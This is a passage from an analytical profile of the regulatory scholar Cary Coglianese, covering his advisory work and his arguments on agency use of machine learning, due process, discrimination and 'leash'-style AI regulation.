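He admitted that other professors might struggle to copy this because it takes so much time. His seminar ran for a full year, while most last one semester, and he read every essay his students published.

Former editors speak well of it. Steve Gillard, who now works at a consulting firm helping federal agencies with rulemaking, said in The Regulatory Review's *The Student Side of RegBlog* that he opened the site on a computer during his job interview. But students who choose a demanding seminar and win a place on its board would probably have done well without it. Coglianese had warned about this kind of selection in his work on agencies.

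The publication's influence is harder to judge. According to the Penn Program on Regulation, *The Regulatory Review* has readers in more than 185 countries, but that figure doesn't show how many readers it has. Its list of contributors is stronger evidence. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, both wrote for it about regulatory capture. Federal judges and several former heads of the White House office that reviews rules have also written for it. These contributors have many other outlets, so they evidently think its readers are worth reaching, though none of this shows that an essay has changed a rule.

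The evidence of outside use is clearer for the Alberta framework. A former head of public transport regulation in the Australian state of Victoria applied it in that job, according to the Australia and New Zealand School of Government. Coglianese was a visiting scholar at the school in 2016, which may have helped the framework reach Australia.

### Advice to the federal government

Coglianese was a public member of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which makes recommendations that agencies can choose whether to follow, from 2016 to 2022. He chaired its rulemaking committee for the last five of those years and has been a senior fellow since. In 2011 he wrote a report for ACUS on agencies' use of electronic media in rulemaking, and in 2019 he wrote another on guidance documents, in which agencies explain how they read their own rules. Guidance is not binding like a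 rule, but a company that ignores it takes a risk, and a small firm may not know it exists. In 2023 he and four other scholars reported on how agencies should disclose their legal materials more generally. He also wrote an ACUS report on machine learning.

His work for the National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, drew more on his research into how rules affect firms. He sat on a committee on performance-based safety regulation in 2016–17 and, from 2017 to 2020, on one that reviewed the inspection of offshore oil and gas platforms. The first committee thought the labels "prescriptive" and "performance-based" were too loose. It preferred to classify rules by whether they govern a firm's actions or the results, and by whether they address one cause of an accident or the overall risk. In 2022 he became chair of a committee on new legal powers the Coast Guard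 might need.

Much of his other recent research concerns how agencies loosen rules. In a 2021 article, he, Gabriel Scheffler and Daniel Walters gave the name "unrules" to waivers, exemptions and other decisions that lift or narrow a legal duty. They used software to search federal statutes and regulations for unrules, and found that these were a large and neglected part of what agencies do. An unrule can spare a firm a pointless expense, but it can also be an unpublicised favour, and courts and the public tend to give unrules less attention than new rules.

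He remains the Shils professor, PPR's director and The Regulatory Review's faculty adviser, and is a faculty fellow at Penn's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy. In August 2025 he spoke to regulators in Melbourne about the framework he had written for Alberta. The Victorian Government (2025) published the main advice from the talk, starting with his advice to build a model that links a regulator's actions to the results it wants.

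## How did he turn to AI, and what does he argue?

In May 2016 the San Francisco Chronicle published Coglianese's piece on machine learning, *Robot Regulators Could Eliminate Human Error*. He was also working on a law review article on the subject with David Lehr, a research affiliate at PPR, and he won a grant from Penn's new Fels Policy Research Initiative to study how governments could use the technology.

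The grant paid for Optimizing Government, a project he set up with his Penn colleague Richard Berk, who used machine learning to forecast crime. According to The Regulatory Review's *Optimizing Government* (2017), they wanted to bring together computer scientists, data analysts, social scientists and lawyers. The Penn Program on Regulation's *Optimizing Government* page lists seven workshops between September 2016 and April 2017. The first was about what machine learning is and why it might be unfair. Later ones covered equal treatment, automated financial advisers, and whether a government that relies on such software can still be democratic.

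His published reasons for turning to AI are about policy. In *Optimizing Regulation for an Optimizing Economy*, Coglianese argued that government would have to follow private companies in building up its capacity to optimise to keep protecting the public from market failures. The article with Lehr also cites his 2004 work on e-rulemaking, where he noted that information technology could change rulemaking in many new ways. His research on whether agency procedures work may also have drawn him to AI, since software that makes decisions is one more procedure to test, though this is inferred from the order of his work rather than taken from his own account.

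### Does the law require a human to decide?

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, asked whether federal agencies could lawfully let software make decisions that officials now make. They explained machine learning with the example of reading handwritten digits. The software goes through labelled examples repeatedly, adjusting its calculations to make fewer errors, without anyone telling it what a 2 looks like. People choose the examples and the goal, but they can't easily say why the software classified a particular scrawl as a 2.

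An agency could use such software to decide individual cases, such as whether someone still qualifies for disability benefits. Rulemaking is harder, because officials need to know what a new rule would cause, and machine learning only makes predictions. Coglianese and Lehr imagined the Occupational Safety and Health Administration building a simulation in which software represents employers and simulates their responses to several possible safety rules. Officials would write the candidate rules and define a good result, and the program would pick the rule that scored best. This would work only in settings that officials understand well enough to simulate, such as the spread of an infection through a hospital, and many regulated industries are too complex.

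American law has always rested on the assumption that a person makes these decisions. Congress may give an agency some of its legislative power only with an "intelligible principle" to guide how the agency uses it. Courts have accepted principles as loose as acting in the public interest. Software cannot run without a much more exact goal than that, so Coglianese and Lehr expected a law authorising its use to meet this requirement easily.

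Courts are more suspicious when Congress gives power to private parties, who may use it for their own benefit. Coglianese and Lehr replied that software has no self-interest and that officials can reject its output or switch it off. They also compared the software to a measuring device. A court had approved the Federal Communications Commission's use of a private company's audience figures in its limits on radio station ownership.

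The comparison with measurement is the weakest step in the argument. An audience figure is one fact that officials use in a decision, whereas the workplace safety program would choose the rule itself. A precise goal can also differ from what Congress wanted. For example, a program designed to minimise reported injuries would score well if employers stopped reporting them. Coglianese and Lehr partly addressed this problem by advising agencies not to leave the choice of goal to junior analysts.

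They also expected courts, under the Chevron doctrine, to defer to an agency that read its statute as allowing automation. They warned that judges might become less deferential, and in 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine. An agency now needs a stronger argument from the wording of its statute.

### Errors, race and reasons

Due process protects people from losing benefits or property without a fair procedure. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, and the cost to the government of more safeguards. Software can cut that cost, so the result depends largely on how often the software makes mistakes.

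In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court accepted a process whose decisions were reversed on appeal 3.3 per cent of the time. Other courts have found rates of about 50 per cent or more too high. Courts have been inconsistent about rates in between, calling 18.96 per cent slight in one case and treating 11.67 per cent as high in another. Coglianese and Lehr thought an algorithm with an error rate below 5 per cent would probably be safe.

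Reversal rates leave out people who never appeal. If an agency wrongly cut off 80 people in every 1,000, and only 33 of them appealed and won, its reversal rate would be 3.3 per cent but its true error rate would be 8 per cent. Tests of an algorithm count every error in the test data, so the algorithm could look worse than the officials while making fewer mistakes. Coglianese and Lehr suggested a delay before each automated decision takes effect, so that people can ask for a hearing. The hearings would also show how the two measures compare.

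A hearing doesn't help claimants much if they can't tell what went wrong, and few claimants or lawyers could find a fault in a statistical model. Coglianese and Lehr therefore wanted agencies to open the model's design to public comment and have independent experts review it. These steps would catch a badly designed model but are less likely to catch a wrong entry in one person's file.

Their argument about discrimination is the most contestable. Someone who challenges a federal decision as discriminatory usually has to show that the government meant to discriminate, or that it classified people by race or another protected trait. The University of Michigan gave undergraduate applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 extra points, and the Supreme Court treated this as a racial classification. Coglianese and Lehr argue that machine learning seldom works that way, because race might raise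 one person's score and lower another's, depending on their age, education and address. Including race can also make predictions more accurate for a minority, because software that ignores it fits its calculations mainly to the larger group.

Coglianese and Lehr also relied on the software being hard to interpret. If nobody can tell how race affected the results, a court can hardly conclude that officials intended the effect. By that reasoning, an agency is safer in court when its system is harder to understand. Judges may also be less receptive to their argument now than in 2017, since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023. Even if agencies could win in court, Coglianese and Lehr thought unequal effects might be the most acute policy concern, and they urged agencies to look for ways to reduce them while weighing any loss of accuracy.

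Agencies must also give reasons for what they do. Courts expect them to explain a model's assumptions and methods, but usually defer to them on technical questions. Coglianese and Lehr concluded that an agency could meet this standard by disclosing the algorithm's goal, its inputs and its general method, even if a contractor's trade secrets kept some details hidden. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2018), they defended a similar position and expected technical advances to make algorithms easier to explain.

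This is close to what agencies already do when they make a rule for a whole industry. It is less satisfactory for a woman who has lost her disability benefit and wants to know what in her file counted against her, because being told that the system is accurate on average doesn't answer her question. Coglianese and Lehr recognised that automated government could seem cold, and cited Coglianese's Alberta report when they urged agencies to treat people with empathy.

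### Is the software better than the officials?

Even if the law allows automation, an agency has to decide when to use it. Coglianese addressed that question in a report for ACUS in 2020, and ACUS adopted a statement on agencies' use of AI that December. He and Alicia Lai, a former research assistant, then developed the report into *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, which the Duke Law Journal published in 2022. They treated human decision-making as a kind of algorithm too, and asked whether a digital algorithm would do better.

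At a Harvard seminar on the project, Coglianese (2021) gave examples of how badly human decision-making can work. Some judges grant Social Security disability benefits in 90 per cent of their cases and others in only 10 per cent, although cases are assigned fairly randomly. Veterans can wait more than two years for a final ruling on their benefits. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai linked such limits of human judgment to major tragedies as well as inefficiency.

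The disability figures are strong evidence that the present system is inconsistent, but weaker evidence for automating it. A program trained on past decisions would learn from the same judges, and could be consistent and still wrong. Coglianese acknowledged that biased software often gets its bias from human decisions, but he thought the bias would probably be easier to find and correct in a program than in a person.

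He also cited a study suggesting that the EPA could use machine learning to improve its targeting of water polluters by 600 per cent. That figure compares the software with picking facilities at random, so it overstates the gain if the EPA's inspectors already choose better than chance.

His framework starts with three conditions. The task needs a precise goal, there must be enough data on similar cases, and the world must not change faster than the data. A claim for black lung benefits might meet them, but an asylum claim probably would not, because it depends on whether the person has a "well-founded fear of persecution".

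If a task qualifies, the agency should compare the software with its current process on accuracy, how each treats the people it deals with, and wider effects on society. It should also consider the risk of lawsuits and public anger. That risk grows with the stakes, and is greater when the software decides alone than when it only advises an official. Coglianese thought agencies sometimes gave too much weight to risks to themselves. He recommended running new software alongside officials before relying on it, and writing disclosure terms into contracts so that a supplier can't later withhold information by claiming trade secrets.

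He did not want agencies to use the *Mathews* test to make this choice. He said the test was almost made for machine learning, because software that is cheaper and more accurate will pass it easily. He also said the test gives too little weight to the effects on everyone else.

The law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron raised a deeper objection in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Agencies have great power because Congress trusts them to be expert and to adapt as conditions change. Calo and Citron argued that agencies that automate carelessly lose both qualities, and with them the justification for their power. They pointed to lawsuits over disability benefits and travel bans in which automated systems had produced bizarre results. They would still let agencies automate, but only with tools that strengthen expertise and the ability to adapt.

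Coglianese drew the opposite conclusion from similar values. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), he argued that responsible automation might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than the present system does. When someone at the Harvard seminar asked about falling trust in government, he replied that people also trust institutions that are fast, consistent and fair. He cited eBay, which settles most disputes without human involvement. The company reports that customers who have used its dispute system are more willing to return than those who never had a problem. But unlike eBay's customers, who can shop elsewhere, a veteran who dislikes a benefits agency's decisions cannot choose another agency.

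One of his own remarks at the seminar supports Calo and Citron. Once software has replaced officials, Coglianese said, the agency loses their expertise and may no longer be able to compare the software with people. An agency could therefore automate on good evidence and be unable to tell ten years later whether automation was still the right choice. It could reduce this problem by having officials keep deciding a sample of cases, but that would use up some of the savings.

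### Guardrails and leashes

Coglianese has also written about how governments should regulate the AI that companies make and use. In this work he returned to management-based regulation, the planning approach that he and David Lazer had studied in food plants. In *Regulating Machine Learning*, Coglianese (2023) argued that the main challenge is AI's variety. The algorithms differ in design and use, and both keep changing.

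In 2025 the journal *Risk Analysis* published *Leashes, not guardrails*, a fuller version of the argument, which he wrote with Colton Crum, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame. They objected to the common demand for AI "guardrails" because engineers can put up a guardrail when they know where the road goes, but nobody knows where AI will go. A program that recommends films and one that looks for tumours can fail in quite different ways, and people keep finding new uses for general-purpose chatbots.

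A fixed rule can therefore fail to prevent the harm it was meant to address. If regulators banned developers from using race as a variable, a program could still discriminate by postcode, and the ban might stop developers from finding and correcting the problem. Performance standards can work for car brakes, but Coglianese explained in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that they often won't work for algorithms. Many voluntary guidelines call for AI to be fair, safe and explainable, but regulators would have to turn those words into something they can test.

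The rules Coglianese and Crum have in mind would work like a leash, which gives a dog room to explore while a person holds the other end. Companies could experiment, provided that they keep watching for harm and respond to it.

One of their examples is a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing the street at night. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but could not classify her or predict whether their paths would cross. The human monitor was allegedly watching television on her phone. The table applies their general proposals to the car.

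| Stage | What the company would do | What a regulator or auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Describe where and how the car will drive, and list what could go wrong, such as a pedestrian on a dark road or an inattentive monitor | Whether the list leaves out any obvious dangers |
| Testing | Test the car in those situations and try deliberately to make it fail | The test results and training data, including the amount of night driving |
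| Operation | Train the monitors and make sure they pay attention | Training records, and evidence that the monitors followed the procedures |
| Revision | Collect reports of problems, correct them and update the plan | Whether the company acted on the reports |

Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night, which could have prevented the crash. That is plausible, but the crash also reveals a weakness in the leash metaphor, because a person was already supervising the car. A rule requiring human oversight would have made little difference unless the company had also planned for human error.

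The strength of the leash would depend on the danger, so Coglianese and Crum would ask what the worst outcome could be. A streaming service might lose a customer over a poor film recommendation, while a robotic pizza delivery car could cause an accident. They would also compare AI with the people who do the same work now, much as Coglianese had advised agencies to do. If a system had already caused trouble, a regulator might test it more often, or the company might need the regulator's approval for its plan.

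They do not reject fixed rules entirely. A regulator could, for example, require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves. The European Union's AI Act also combines the two approaches. It bans some uses of AI and requires companies to continuously manage the risks of high-risk systems.

### Who checks the companies?

An obvious objection is that companies would be assessing themselves. Solow-Niederman warned in *Administering Artificial Intelligence* that large private firms dominate AI development and that this could lead to private governance without democratic accountability. The paper does not discuss Coglianese's proposal, but a law that lets those firms decide what counts as a risk could make the problem worse.

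Coglianese and Crum accept that firms may "go through the motions", so they argue that regulators or other outsiders must audit them, with access to information about how the firms trained and operate their systems. In his essay for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese admitted that the evidence for long-term success is less clear. Companies may take the work seriously at first and later treat it as paperwork, so regulators need enough skill and persistence to judge its quality.

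He and Crum point out that toxic pollution fell in states with planning laws and that food-borne illness fell after food companies had to plan for safety. These precedents are encouraging, but health officials can count many cases of food poisoning, whereas a job applicant may never learn that software rejected her unfairly. The problem of measuring results, which he and Lazer had recognised in food plants, may be worse with AI.

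Audits help only if the auditors are independent and know what to look for. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Coglianese and Crum leave open whether regulators or private auditors should do the audits, and whether the public should see the results. Skilled public officials would still matter either way. In an essay that also advertised a Penn course for regulators, Coglianese called successful regulation "ultimately more relational than technological" and stressed the need for a committed public workforce.

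His approach also assumes there will be time to learn from mistakes. That is reasonable for a biased hiring program, which a company can withdraw and correct. If a system could cause a catastrophe the first time it fails, the case for a ban or official approval before release is stronger. Coglianese and Crum would allow regulators to approve plans in some cases and to set fixed rules for well-understood risks. But a new kind of catastrophe might not be well understood in advance, and then the public would depend on the company's plan and on whoever had checked it.
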